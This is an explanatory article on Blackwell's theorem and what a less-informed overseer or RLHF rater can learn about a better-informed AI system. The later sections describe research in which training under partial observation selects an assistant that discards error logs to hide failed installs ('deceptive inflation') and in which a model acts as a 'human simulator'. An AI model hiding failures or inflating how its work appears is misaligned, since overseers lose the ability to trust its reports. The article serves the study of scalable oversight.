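# What a less-informed overseer can learn about a better-informed AI system

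## Comparing what two observers know: Blackwell's theorem

An AI system often has more information than the person who supervises it. A coding model may have read every file it changed and run the tests many times, while the engineer who approves the change reads a summary and a few dozen lines of code. The engineer is an *overseer*, the person or weaker model that must judge, train or rely on a better-informed AI system. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system reliably. How well these methods can work depends on how much of the system's information the overseer can obtain, and on how much worse the overseer's decisions are without the rest.

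The overseer's disadvantage has an exact theory in one important case, where everything the overseer observes is a noisy or coarsened version of what the system observes. For example, a summary of a test log is a coarsened log, and a tired reading of the summary adds noise. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell, a statistician then at Howard University, worked out how to compare two such observers. He wrote about sampling procedures in statistics, and economists later used the theory to study decisions under uncertainty. The same mathematics applies to an AI system and its overseer.

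### States, signals and garblings

A *state* is an unknown fact that matters for a decision, such as whether a code patch is sound. An observer starts with a *prior*, which is a probability for each possible state, and then sees a *signal*. The *information structure* gives the probability of each signal value in each state. With finitely many states and signal values, it is a table with one row per state, one column per signal value, and every row summing to 1. Statisticians call this table an *experiment*. Bayes' rule combines the prior, the table and the observed value into a *posterior*, which is the observer's probability for each state after seeing the signal.

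A signal has no worth until somebody has to act on it. A *decision problem* consists of a set of actions and a payoff $u(a,\theta)$ for taking action $a$ in state $\theta$. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, measures the value of a signal $s$ as the difference between the best expected payoff with the signal and the best expected payoff without it:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big]-\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)].$$

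This number is never negative, since an observer can always ignore the signal. It can be zero.

Now take two observers of the same state. Write $P$ for the model's table and $Q$ for the overseer's. The overseer's signal is a *garbling* of the model's if there is a third table $M$, with nonnegative entries and rows that sum to 1, such that

$$Q = PM.$$

Each row of $M$ gives the probabilities that one value of the model's signal turns into each value of the overseer's. The state does not appear in $M$, so the noise can depend on what the model saw but not on the state itself. If $M$ contains only zeros and ones, there is no randomness, and the garbling just merges some values of the model's signal. If an observer takes two independent readings from an instrument and forgets one, the remaining reading is a garbling of the pair.

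### The patch

Suppose a patch is sound or flawed with equal probability. The model's signal about the patch is right 90% of the time in either state. The overseer gets that signal only after noise has flipped it with probability 0.25, so the overseer is right with probability $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.7$. As tables, with the states sound and flawed as rows and the signals "good" and "bad" as columns:

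$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}}_{P}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}}_{M}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}.$$

Approving a sound patch earns 1, approving a flawed one loses 4, and rejecting earns 0. If $p$ is the probability that the patch is sound, approval has expected payoff $p-4(1-p)=5p-4$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.8. With no signal, $p$ is 0.5, so it is best to reject. A good signal raises the overseer's $p$ only to 0.7, so it is still best to reject, and the overseer's signal is worth nothing. A good signal raises the model's $p$ to 0.9, where approval has expected payoff 0.5. Good signals arrive half the time, so the model's signal is worth 0.25. An observer who knew whether the patch was sound would earn 0.5 on average.

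The overseer's signal is not empty. By Shannon's measure, mutual information, it carries about 0.12 bits about the patch, against 0.53 bits for the model's signal. But the overseer would reject the patch whichever value came up, and a signal that never changes the decision has no value for it. Change the price of a mistake and the picture changes too:

| Cost of approving a flawed patch | Value of the overseer's signal | Value of the model's signal |
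|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, flaws do so little harm that the overseer approves everything. In the bottom row, they do so much harm that even the model's 90% is not enough to justify approval. In the rows between, the overseer loses between half and all of the value of the model's signal. No single number, such as "70% accurate" or "0.12 bits", determines how much the overseer loses. But the value in the model's column is at least as large as the overseer's in every row, and Blackwell's theorem explains why this holds for any payoffs.

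### The theorem

For two information structures $P$ and $Q$ over the same states, the following claims are equivalent.

1. $Q$ is a garbling of $P$.
2. In every decision problem, and from every prior, the best expected payoff with $P$ is at least as high as the best expected payoff with $Q$.
3. From every prior, $P$ spreads posteriors more widely than $Q$ around the same mean. More exactly, each posterior that $Q$ can produce is an average of posteriors that $P$ can produce, with weights that add up to the right overall frequencies.

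The mean in claim 3 is the prior, because an observer's posteriors always average to the belief the observer started with. When claim 1 holds, $P$ is above $Q$ in the *Blackwell order*.

H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman had suggested comparing experiments by what a decision maker can achieve with them. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that someone with the original signal can decide at least as well as someone with a garbled version. He proved the converse for two states but left it open for three or more. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved it for finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

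The easy direction of the theorem says that if the overseer's signal is a garbling of the model's, then the model's signal allows decisions that are at least as good. Suppose $Q=PM$. Somebody who holds the model's signal can use $M$ to draw a simulated overseer's signal from it, then apply any rule the overseer might follow. In each state the simulated signal has the same distribution as the real one, so the actions also have the same distribution and the expected payoff is the same. The best rule for the model's signal must do at least as well as this imitation. In the patch example, imitating the overseer means flipping the model's signal a quarter of the time, which wastes information.

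Comparing posteriors leads to the same conclusion and shows where the loss comes from. When the two signals differ only by noise, someone who knows both has the same posterior as the model, because the noise carries no information about the state. The overseer's posterior is therefore the average of the model's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities given what the overseer saw. After a good signal, the overseer should think the model's signal was good with probability 0.75 and bad with probability 0.25, which gives a posterior of $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$. Let $h(p)$ be the best expected payoff at belief $p$. It is the maximum of several straight lines, one per action, so it is convex. By Jensen's inequality, averaging beliefs before applying $h$ can lower the result but never raise it. For the patch, $h(p)=\max(0,\,5p-4)$, which is flat up to 0.8 and then rises. Both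 of the overseer's posteriors, 0.3 and 0.7, lie on the flat part, while one of the model's, 0.9, lies on the rising part.

Proving that better decisions imply garbling is harder, because claim 2 provides a good rule for each decision problem separately, while claim 1 needs one table $M$ that works for all of them. Liang gives a short proof, based on one by Henrique de Oliveira. It uses an artificial task in which the possible actions are the values of the overseer's signal. Someone who has the model's signal and may randomize can produce, across the states, any table of the form $PM$. These tables form a closed, bounded and convex set. If the overseer's table $Q$ lies outside this set, a hyperplane separates it from the set, so there are numbers $v(a,\theta)$ for which $Q$ scores strictly higher than every $PM$. Using those numbers as payoffs, with all states equally likely, gives a decision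 problem in which an overseer who takes the action matching the observed signal does better than anyone could with the model's signal. So if the overseer does not do better in any decision problem, $Q$ must lie in the set, which means $Q=PM$ for some $M$.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves the same result using a two-player game. One player picks a decision rule for the overseer's signal, the other picks a garbling of the model's signal, and the payoff is the difference in expected loss. If every decision rule has some garbling that does at least as well, an equilibrium of the game gives a single garbling that does at least as well against all of them. That garbling must match $Q$ in every entry, because if it made any signal value too likely in some state, the first player could choose a rule that put losses on exactly that combination.

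The equivalence makes it possible to check the order without testing every decision problem, because determining whether some $M$ satisfies $Q=PM$ is a linear program, a standard kind of computation. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* also notes that if the comparison of posteriors holds at one prior that gives every state some probability, it holds at every prior, so checking one such prior is enough.

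An overseer cannot undo a garbling one case at a time. The matrix $M$ in the patch example has an inverse, but the inverse contains negative entries, so no procedure can turn one of the overseer's signals back into the model's. Over many patches, the overseer can use the inverse to estimate the model's overall rate of good signals, though not to identify which patches they belonged to. If 60% of the overseer's signals are good and the flip rate is known to be 0.25, then about 70% of the model's signals were good, because $0.25+0.5\times0.7=0.6$.

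If the overseer's signal merges values instead of flipping them, the overseer may be unable to learn even how often each value occurs. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) applies this way of ranking observers to the evaluation of AI systems. It models an evaluator as someone who sorts what a system does into cells and cannot tell apart the members of a cell. Such an evaluator can detect a change in behavior if and only if the change alters the frequencies of the cells. On this account, the limit lies in the relation between the evaluator and the system, so trying harder to elicit behavior from the system does not remove it.

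All of this assumes that observers update by Bayes' rule. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) reports that, under some other updating rules, a more informative signal can lower the payoff in at least one decision problem.

### Signals that the order does not rank

The Blackwell order is partial, and most pairs of signals that come to mind are unranked. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) gives a simple three-state example, adapted here to patches. Suppose a patch is sound, slow or insecure, each with probability one third. One reviewer learns only whether it is sound, and another learns only whether it is insecure. Both must say whether the patch is insecure, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The security reviewer always scores 1. The soundness reviewer knows the answer when the patch is sound and otherwise faces even odds, for an average of 2/3.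 Someone with no information who always answers "no" also averages 2/3, so the soundness signal has no value in this task. If the question is instead whether the patch is sound, the two reviewers' scores are swapped. Each reviewer does better than the other on one of the two questions, so neither signal can be a garbling of the other.

Wang also considers an overseer who has both sources and picks one after learning what the decision is. In every problem, this freedom to pick is at least as good as a service that tosses a coin to choose the reviewer and reports which one it chose, although neither reviewer alone is. Wang proves that this pattern is general. A set of sources is at least as good as a single benchmark source in every problem only if some fixed lottery over the set, with the chosen source disclosed, ranks at least as high as the benchmark in the Blackwell order.

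Even when a patch can only be sound or flawed, two tests can be unranked, meaning that neither is at least as good for every decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) uses two noisy channels that mirror each other. As tests on a patch, one flags 90% of flawed patches and never flags a sound one, and the other certifies 90% of sound patches and never certifies a flawed one. At the original payoffs, where approving a flawed patch loses 4, approving every unflagged patch earns 0.30 on average and approving only certified patches earns 0.45. If that loss drops to 0.25, the flagging test earns 0.4875 and the certifying test still earns 0.45, so the better test for an overseer depends on how much is lost by approving a flawed patch.

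A small change in a signal's probabilities can also stop another signal from ranking above it. Blackwell ends the 1951 paper with a signal that takes one of two values, where the probability of the first value is 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states. Its two-valued garblings are exactly the signals whose probability in the middle state is the average of the probabilities in the other two. A signal with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 fails this condition. It reveals almost nothing about the state, but Blackwell's much sharper signal doesn't rank above it, because the weaker signal is more useful in some decision problem where very little is at stake.

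A decision problem like that matters little, and a measure due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam gives a way to ignore it. Le Cam (1974) calls it *deficiency* in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*. In Wang's formulation, each garbling of $P$ is judged by the state in which its distribution differs most from that of $Q$, where the difference between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. The deficiency is the smallest worst-case difference that any garbling achieves. It is zero when $Q$ is an exact garbling of $P$. It also equals the largest advantage in expected payoff that $Q$ can have over $P$ in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, so the error in imitating $Q$ and the decision maker's loss from having $P$ instead of $Q$ are in the same units.

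For Blackwell's feeble signal the deficiency is 0.0025, because the sharp signal can imitate it with probabilities 0.4875, 0.5025 and 0.5175, each off by a quarter of a percentage point. The deficiency is much larger in the other direction. The overseer of the patch, trying to imitate the model, can at best repeat the 70% signal in place of the 90% one, which gives a deficiency of 0.2. On a task that scores 1 for naming the state correctly and 0 otherwise, the overseer's expected score is lower than the model's by the full 0.2. Hardly any real overseer will see an exact garbling of what a real system sees, so deficiency is probably more useful in practice.

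Mutual information can rank any two signals for a given prior, but its ranking doesn't always imply a Blackwell ordering. Garbling a signal never increases its information about the state, so a signal that ranks higher in the Blackwell order has at least as much mutual information with the state. However, Rauh and colleagues stress that one channel can carry at least as much Shannon information as another for every prior and still be less useful in some decision problem.

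### Being less informed and having nothing to add

The Blackwell order compares two tables that each describe one signal on its own, so it does not account for how the two signals are related. This matters for an overseer because the order covers the claim "the model's signal is more informative than mine" but not the claim "my signal adds nothing to the model's". Börgers calls $P$ *more informative* than $Q$ if $P$ supports at least as good decisions, and says $P$ makes $Q$ *redundant* if having both supports no better decisions than having $P$ alone. Redundancy depends on the joint distribution of the two signals.

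Liang illustrates the gap with two noisy measurements of the same quantity, whose errors have variance 1 and variance 2. The noisier measurement is a garbling of the other in Blackwell's order, because one could produce an equally noisy measurement by adding error to the better one. If the noisier measurement was actually produced that way, it is redundant. But if its error is independent of the other measurement's error, it adds information about the quantity, and an observer should want both.

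The patch shows how much can hang on this. Keep the overseer at 70% accuracy and the model at 90%, but let the overseer's mistakes be independent of the model's in each state, as they might be if the overseer ran a separate test. The two tables are the same as before, so the model still stands above the overseer in the Blackwell order. Suppose approving a flawed patch costs 9. Then neither signal is worth anything alone. But when both are good, the probability that the patch is sound is about 0.95, and approving in just those cases earns

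$$\tfrac12\,(0.9\times0.7)-\tfrac12\,(0.1\times0.3)\times 9 = 0.18$$

on average. If the overseer's signal is a flipped copy of the model's, the pair is worth exactly what the model's signal is worth, which at this price is nothing.

A strictly less-informed overseer, one who sees only a noisy or coarsened version of what the system sees, is like the flipped copy. Assuming this is stronger than assuming that the system ranks above the overseer in the Blackwell order, and accuracy figures cannot establish it. If a model scores 90% and its human reviewers score 70%, the reviewers might contribute nothing, or they might catch a valuable share of the model's errors. Telling these cases apart requires checking whether the reviewers are right more often than chance on the items the model gets wrong.

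Other evidence can complicate the ranking in a similar way. Blackwell's 1951 paper calls one experiment "sufficient" for another if the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved that this relation still holds after both observers receive the same additional signal, provided that this signal is independent of the other two in each state. Without independence, the relation may no longer hold. For example, if both observers receive a copy of the model's own signal, the model learns nothing new, but an overseer with a separate test now has two signals and is better informed than the model.

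### The order as an account of knowledge

One proposal in AI alignment research uses the Blackwell order to define knowledge formally. Overseers want to find out what a system knows even when they do not trust its answers, and to do that they need to say what counts as knowledge. A robot vacuum cleaner that has developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology might be a reason for alarm, while one that has only stored recordings of people, from which someone could in principle work out the psychology, is much less worrying. Mutual information does not distinguish the two robots, because computation adds no information to a recording. The proposal starts from the idea that knowledge is information kept because it is useful for a wide range of goals. Blackwell's theorem gives "useful" a precise meaning and quantifies over every goal.

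The proposal addresses the difficulty posed by Rauh and colleagues' example. In terms of patches, the example has three states and two reports, each either 0 or 1.

| State | Probability | Chance that report A is 0 | Chance that report B is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| obsolete | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1 |
| flawed | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| sound | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The overseer earns 1 for rejecting a flawed patch or approving a sound one, and 0 otherwise, so its decision on an obsolete patch doesn't affect the payoff. Obsolete and flawed patches together form a single coarse state, "unfit". Report A depends only on whether the patch is unfit. Report B is also 0 for two thirds of unfit patches on average, so it distinguishes unfit patches from sound ones exactly as well as A, and it also responds to the difference between obsolete and flawed. The best rule for A nevertheless earns 1/2, while the best rule for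 B earns only 3/8. Report B carries more Shannon information about the state, but it is better at identifying obsolete patches, where the decision doesn't matter, at the expense of accuracy about flawed ones.

Rauh and colleagues find this paradoxical, and take it as a sign of how hard it is to formalize "knowing more". A reply to the proposal argues that there is no paradox, because the claim that A and B are equally good covers only decision problems whose payoffs depend only on whether the patch is unfit. The problem in which A wins pays differently for obsolete and flawed patches, so the claim doesn't cover it. This argument seems right. Rauh and colleagues also point out that if one signal is a garbling of another, it remains so after the same blurring of the state is applied to both. The example is therefore not a case in which blurring the state reverses a ranking, though it is easy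 to misremember as one.

The reply also contains a more damaging objection to the proposal itself. The Blackwell order admits every payoff function, so any piece of information is useful under some payoff, and the order cannot separate knowledge from clutter. Narrower payoffs or limits on computation might help, but the same repairs could be made to Shannon's measure. In the vacuum cleaner example, any theory of psychology that a robot computes from its recordings is a garbling of them, so the Blackwell order ranks the recordings at least as high as the theory. The proposal ends with the admission that it still cannot identify which robot understands people. None of this weakens Blackwell's theorem as an account of what an overseer loses by seeing less, because that account should cover all decision problems.

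### Reasoning and values

The recordings rank so high because the theory assumes that observers draw every conclusion their signals support, however much computation that takes. For reasoners with limited time, signals that are equivalent in the Blackwell order can differ greatly in usefulness. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives the example of a string of bits and a scrambled copy of it. The copy completely determines the original, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, any efficient reasoner who sees only the copy can do little better than guess at simple questions about the original.

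The theory also assumes that the payoffs are known and only the state of the world is uncertain. An overseer deciding on a patch may know things the model does not, such as how much an outage would hurt or which shortcuts the team will tolerate. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a situation in which the human privately knows her reward function and the AI privately knows the quality of the action it proposes. Tong finds a region of avoidable harm in which the AI knows that the action is harmful and a shutdown would help, but the human, who trusts her prior and looks only one step ahead, declines to intervene. Tong attributes the harm to communication that is not credible. Counting the overseer's values as part of the state does not let Blackwell's theorem rank the two observers, because she then observes a part of the state that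 the model does not, and her signal is no longer a garbling of the model's.

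## Human raters who see only part of what an AI did

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train AI assistants. People compare two samples of an assistant's work and choose the better one, an algorithm fits a score to their choices, and further training pushes the assistant toward work that scores well. If the raters see only a log or a summary while the assistant sees the machine it is working on, they are strictly less-informed overseers. The engineer with the patch could at most make a poor decision. Raters are in a worse position because training on their mistakes shifts the assistant's behavior toward whatever they misjudge in its favor.

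*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early case in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behavior.

### What training learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze RLHF when an assistant observes its whole environment and its raters do not. Call the sequence of situations that the assistant passes through a *run*, $s$. In the vocabulary of Blackwell's theorem, the whole run is the unknown state. The *return* $G(s)$ is what the run is worth to the rater, added up over its individual situations. In the usual model, raters who see entire runs choose $s$ over $s'$ with probability

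$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose the better run. Since $\sigma$ has an inverse, the frequencies of their choices reveal the difference in return between any two runs. That fixes $G$ up to an added constant, which makes no difference to which behavior is best.

Suppose the rater sees only a log $o$. An *observation rule* gives the probability of each log for each run. It plays the part of the garbling matrix $M$, because the assistant sees the run itself and the log depends on nothing else. After reading the log, the rater assigns a probability $B(s\mid o)$ to each run. These beliefs form a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ with one row per log and one column per run, and the rater values a log at its expected return,

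$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s).$$

A standard algorithm treats the rater's choices between logs as judgments of the runs behind them. If every run produces one definite log $O(s)$, the algorithm learns, up to a constant,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=(\mathbf{B}G)(O(s)).$$

A *policy* is the assistant's rule for choosing actions. Let $J$ be a policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average $G_{\text{obs}}$. The rater wants the policy with the highest $J$, but given enough comparisons, training selects the one with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, whose logs look best. Lang and colleagues show that this also holds for direct preference optimization, a variant that trains the assistant on the comparisons without fitting a separate score.

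### An installer that hides its errors

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a package that needs the drivers) with normal logging, or try to install CUDA with an added instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the installation fails and the errors are discarded, the log mentions only the drivers, just as it would if the assistant had stopped after installing them.

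The drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees a drivers-only log thinks it has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. The rater then values that log at $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-5)=-2$, while a log with a visible error is worth $-4$.

| After installing the drivers | True average return $J$ | Return as it looks to the rater, $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
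|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore selects the policy that discards errors, unless the rater is very suspicious. If hiding a failure carries an extra penalty of $r$, concealment looks better than open logging whenever the rater's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$, which is 5/6 here. This is because a visible error proves failure, while a log that shows only the drivers always leaves some chance that nothing went wrong.

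If the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the assistant should stop after the drivers. But as long as success is possible, standard training never selects stopping, however suspicious the rater is. An attempt with discarded errors either leaves the same log as stopping or produces a visible success, so on average it must look better than stopping. Greater suspicion only changes which wrong behavior training selects. With a success rate of 10% and a suspicion of 90%, stopping is worth 1 but looks like −4.4 to the rater. Trying with errors visible is worth −2.5 and looks like −2.5, because the log shows what happened, so training selects it even though it will probably fail.

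### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure. A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't, and its *underestimation error* is the reverse. Write $E^+$ and $E^-$ for a policy's averages of the two. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

- **deceptive inflation** if its $E^+$ is higher and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher;
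- **overjustification** if its $E^-$ is lower and its $J$ is lower.

Discarding the errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and the open attempt that was bound to fail is an example of overjustification. Informing the rater is usually good, but it can take more effort than it is worth. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan.

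Their theorem covers the case where every run produces one definite log. Take a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$, and compare it with one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. The trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity. For any run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error is $G_{\text{obs}}-G$, so for any policy

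$$E^+-E^-=J_{\text{obs}}-J.$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the reference, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$. A higher $E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

So the theorem describes what form the failure takes when training goes wrong, but not how often that happens. The definitions don't require any intention to deceive, and they are broader than their names suggest. In a companion example, an assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library whose normal installation shows no message when it succeeds. If the rater optimistically assumes that silence means success, training selects an assistant that stops after Python and still gets credit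 for NumPy. That policy counts as deceptive inflation, and formally also as overjustification, even though the assistant does nothing to justify itself to the rater.

Raters cannot always prevent all this by choosing differently. Suppose the best and second-best outcomes look the same, and attempts at the best one occasionally end in a third outcome that looks different. Raters have to give the best and second-best outcomes the same score. If that score is higher than the third outcome's, training selects the second-best outcome, because aiming for it always earns the higher score. If it is lower, training selects the third outcome. Either way, training never favors attempting the best outcome.

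The gap between appearance and value disappears if the rater knows the assistant's policy and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. Then $J_{\text{obs}}=J$ for every policy, because posteriors average to the prior, which is also the fact behind Blackwell's third condition. In the CUDA example, a rater who knows that the assistant always discards errors is certain that a drivers-only log conceals a failure, and the policy's apparent return falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3. Such a rater could give correct feedback without seeing any logs, by working out the policy's average return. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Still, it shows that the score becomes inflated when training changes the policy and the rater's beliefs don't change to match, since coarse logs alone don't inflate the score on average.

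### What feedback can reveal when the beliefs are known

Standard training causes part of the problem by treating a rater's judgment of a log as a judgment of the run itself. Even if developers knew $\mathbf{B}$ exactly and interpreted every choice correctly, they could learn only $\mathbf{B}G$ from the choices, up to a constant. If $\mathbf{B}$ maps the difference between two return functions to zero, the two produce identical feedback, so no algorithm can tell them apart without further assumptions.

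Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns rewards for individual situations into returns for runs. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits all the feedback if and only if

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\ker\mathbf{B}$ is the set of return functions that $\mathbf{B}$ sends to zero, and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards can produce. They call the intersection the *ambiguity*.

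A small case makes this concrete. A task can end in success, visible failure or hidden failure, and the value of each can be anything. Success and hidden failure both leave a clean log, which the rater takes to mean success with probability 0.8. Then

$$\mathbf{B}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0&0.2\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{B}\begin{pmatrix}t\\0\\-4t\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

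Adding $t$ to the value of success and subtracting $4t$ from the value of hidden failure leaves every rating unchanged:

| $t$ | Success | Visible failure | Hidden failure | Rating of a clean log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −5 | −20 | 4 |
| −6 | 4 | −5 | 4 | 4 |
| −8 | 2 | −5 | 12 | 4 |

If the top row is correct, the feedback fits the bottom row equally well, and an assistant trained on the bottom row should try to fail secretly. More ratings would not help developers tell which row is correct, but a little knowledge about values would. If they know that a hidden failure is no better than a visible one, success must be worth at least 6.25, which rules out both lower rows.

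Noise in the logs doesn't necessarily create ambiguity. In the patch example from Blackwell's setting, the overseer's signal is right 70% of the time. The overseer rates a good signal at 0.7 times the value of a sound patch plus 0.3 times the value of a flawed one, and reverses the weights for a bad signal. The two ratings differ by 0.4 times the true difference in value, so dividing by 0.4 recovers the true difference. Lang and colleagues show more generally that if the noise is invertible and a Bayesian rater considers every run possible, the rater's choices determine the return.

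Whether there is ambiguity affects how much of the system's information an overseer can use. When there is none, developers can recover $G$ and apply it to full runs that no rater has seen. The raters still can't tell which runs went well, but they have conveyed what they value, and the assistant can combine that with everything it observes. By this reasoning, which goes a step beyond the theorem, the overseer ultimately loses nothing from a garbled view, provided that the beliefs are known and the score applies to full runs rather than to logs.

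The NumPy example shows how the structure of a task can remove an ambiguity. One log could mean either that the assistant stopped after installing Python or that NumPy installed silently. Other logs have only one possible meaning: the assistant stopped at once, failed to install NumPy without Python, or failed to install NumPy after installing Python. The difference between the ratings of the last two gives the value of installing Python, and adding that to the value of stopping at once gives the value of stopping after Python. The rating of the ambiguous log then gives the value of silent success. This method doesn't work in the CUDA example, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was discarding errors. The ratings determine only a weighted average of the values of those two cases, so the feedback fits a reward function that favors discarding errors.

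Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose choices follow the model exactly. They fitted rewards to the rater's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs, once assuming that the rater saw everything and once using the correct $\mathbf{B}$. They then computed the best policy for each set of rewards.

| Task and success rate | Rater's belief about the ambiguous log | Best action | Standard training | Training with the correct $\mathbf{B}$ |
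|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | log errors | discard errors | discard errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | stop | log errors | stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | install normally | stop | install normally |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | install normally | install with long log | install normally |

Standard training was wrong in all four cases, and correcting for the rater's beliefs fixed three of them. The theory predicts ambiguity in the case that still failed. It also predicts ambiguity in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. When they varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties, the behavior switched exactly where the formula predicted for CUDA, and close to the predicted point for NumPy. These experiments check the mathematics with an artificial rater, and they provide little evidence about how well anyone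 could write down $\mathbf{B}$ for real people.

When there is no ambiguity, a small error in $\mathbf{B}$ causes an at most proportional error in the inferred return, with a factor that grows as $\mathbf{B}$ gets closer to losing information. In the NumPy example, the last step divides by the probability the rater assigns to silent success, so the estimate is very sensitive to errors in $\mathbf{B}$ when that probability is close to zero. When ambiguity remains, even a perfect $\mathbf{B}$ does not guarantee improvement. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than standard training does.

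### Beliefs about features

Nobody holds a probability distribution over everything that might have happened on a computer, so Lang and Forré replace beliefs about runs with beliefs about *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or simple. Let $\lambda(s)$ list how strongly each feature is present in a run $s$, let $\epsilon(o)$ list how strongly the rater believes each feature is present after seeing $o$, and let $w$ list how much the rater values each feature. The true return is $\lambda(s)\cdot w$, and the rating is $\epsilon(o)\cdot w$. If every $\lambda(s)$ is a weighted sum of the rater's beliefs $\epsilon(o)$, the same weighted sum of ratings gives the true return, which removes the ambiguity. Lang and Forré call a belief model with no ambiguity *complete*.

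One of their examples concerns security flaws in code. A rater judges four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the rater believes none of the blocks is vulnerable, the ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and they are consistent with a reward function that favors vulnerabilities. Adding a block that has a vulnerability the rater notices, but is otherwise like the misjudged one, provides the missing information. If the rater scores the new block −3 and the misjudged one +2, the vulnerability lowers the score by 5, so the true value of the misjudged block is also −3. The rater still misses the flaw in that block, but anyone who knows which flaws the rater notices can correct the score.

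The weak point is the assumption that someone knows the rater's true belief model. Lang and Forré relax it by requiring only a model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the true model can. If a covering model is also complete, any values that fit the ratings give the right return. The two requirements are in tension because a richer model is more likely to cover the true one but leaves at least as much ambiguity.

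Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models as a source of rich models. Interpretability researchers have found that linear maps can extract human-understandable features from these representations, which gives some reason to expect coverage. The proposal is preliminary. A model that represents a rater's beliefs well could also act as a *human simulator*, which answers with what the overseer would believe instead of what the model itself knows.

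### Assistants that share the human's goals

Much of the trouble so far comes from training an assistant to earn good ratings. An *assistance game* removes that incentive by giving the human and the assistant the same payoff. Only the human knows the reward function, so the assistant has to learn it from what she does. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether such an assistant would ever reduce what the human can see. They say an action interferes if another action has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a signal that is strictly more informative in Blackwell's order.

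In a version of the CUDA example, logging is off and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she should decline, for a payoff of 0. A log lets her run it only when CUDA works, for an average payoff of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

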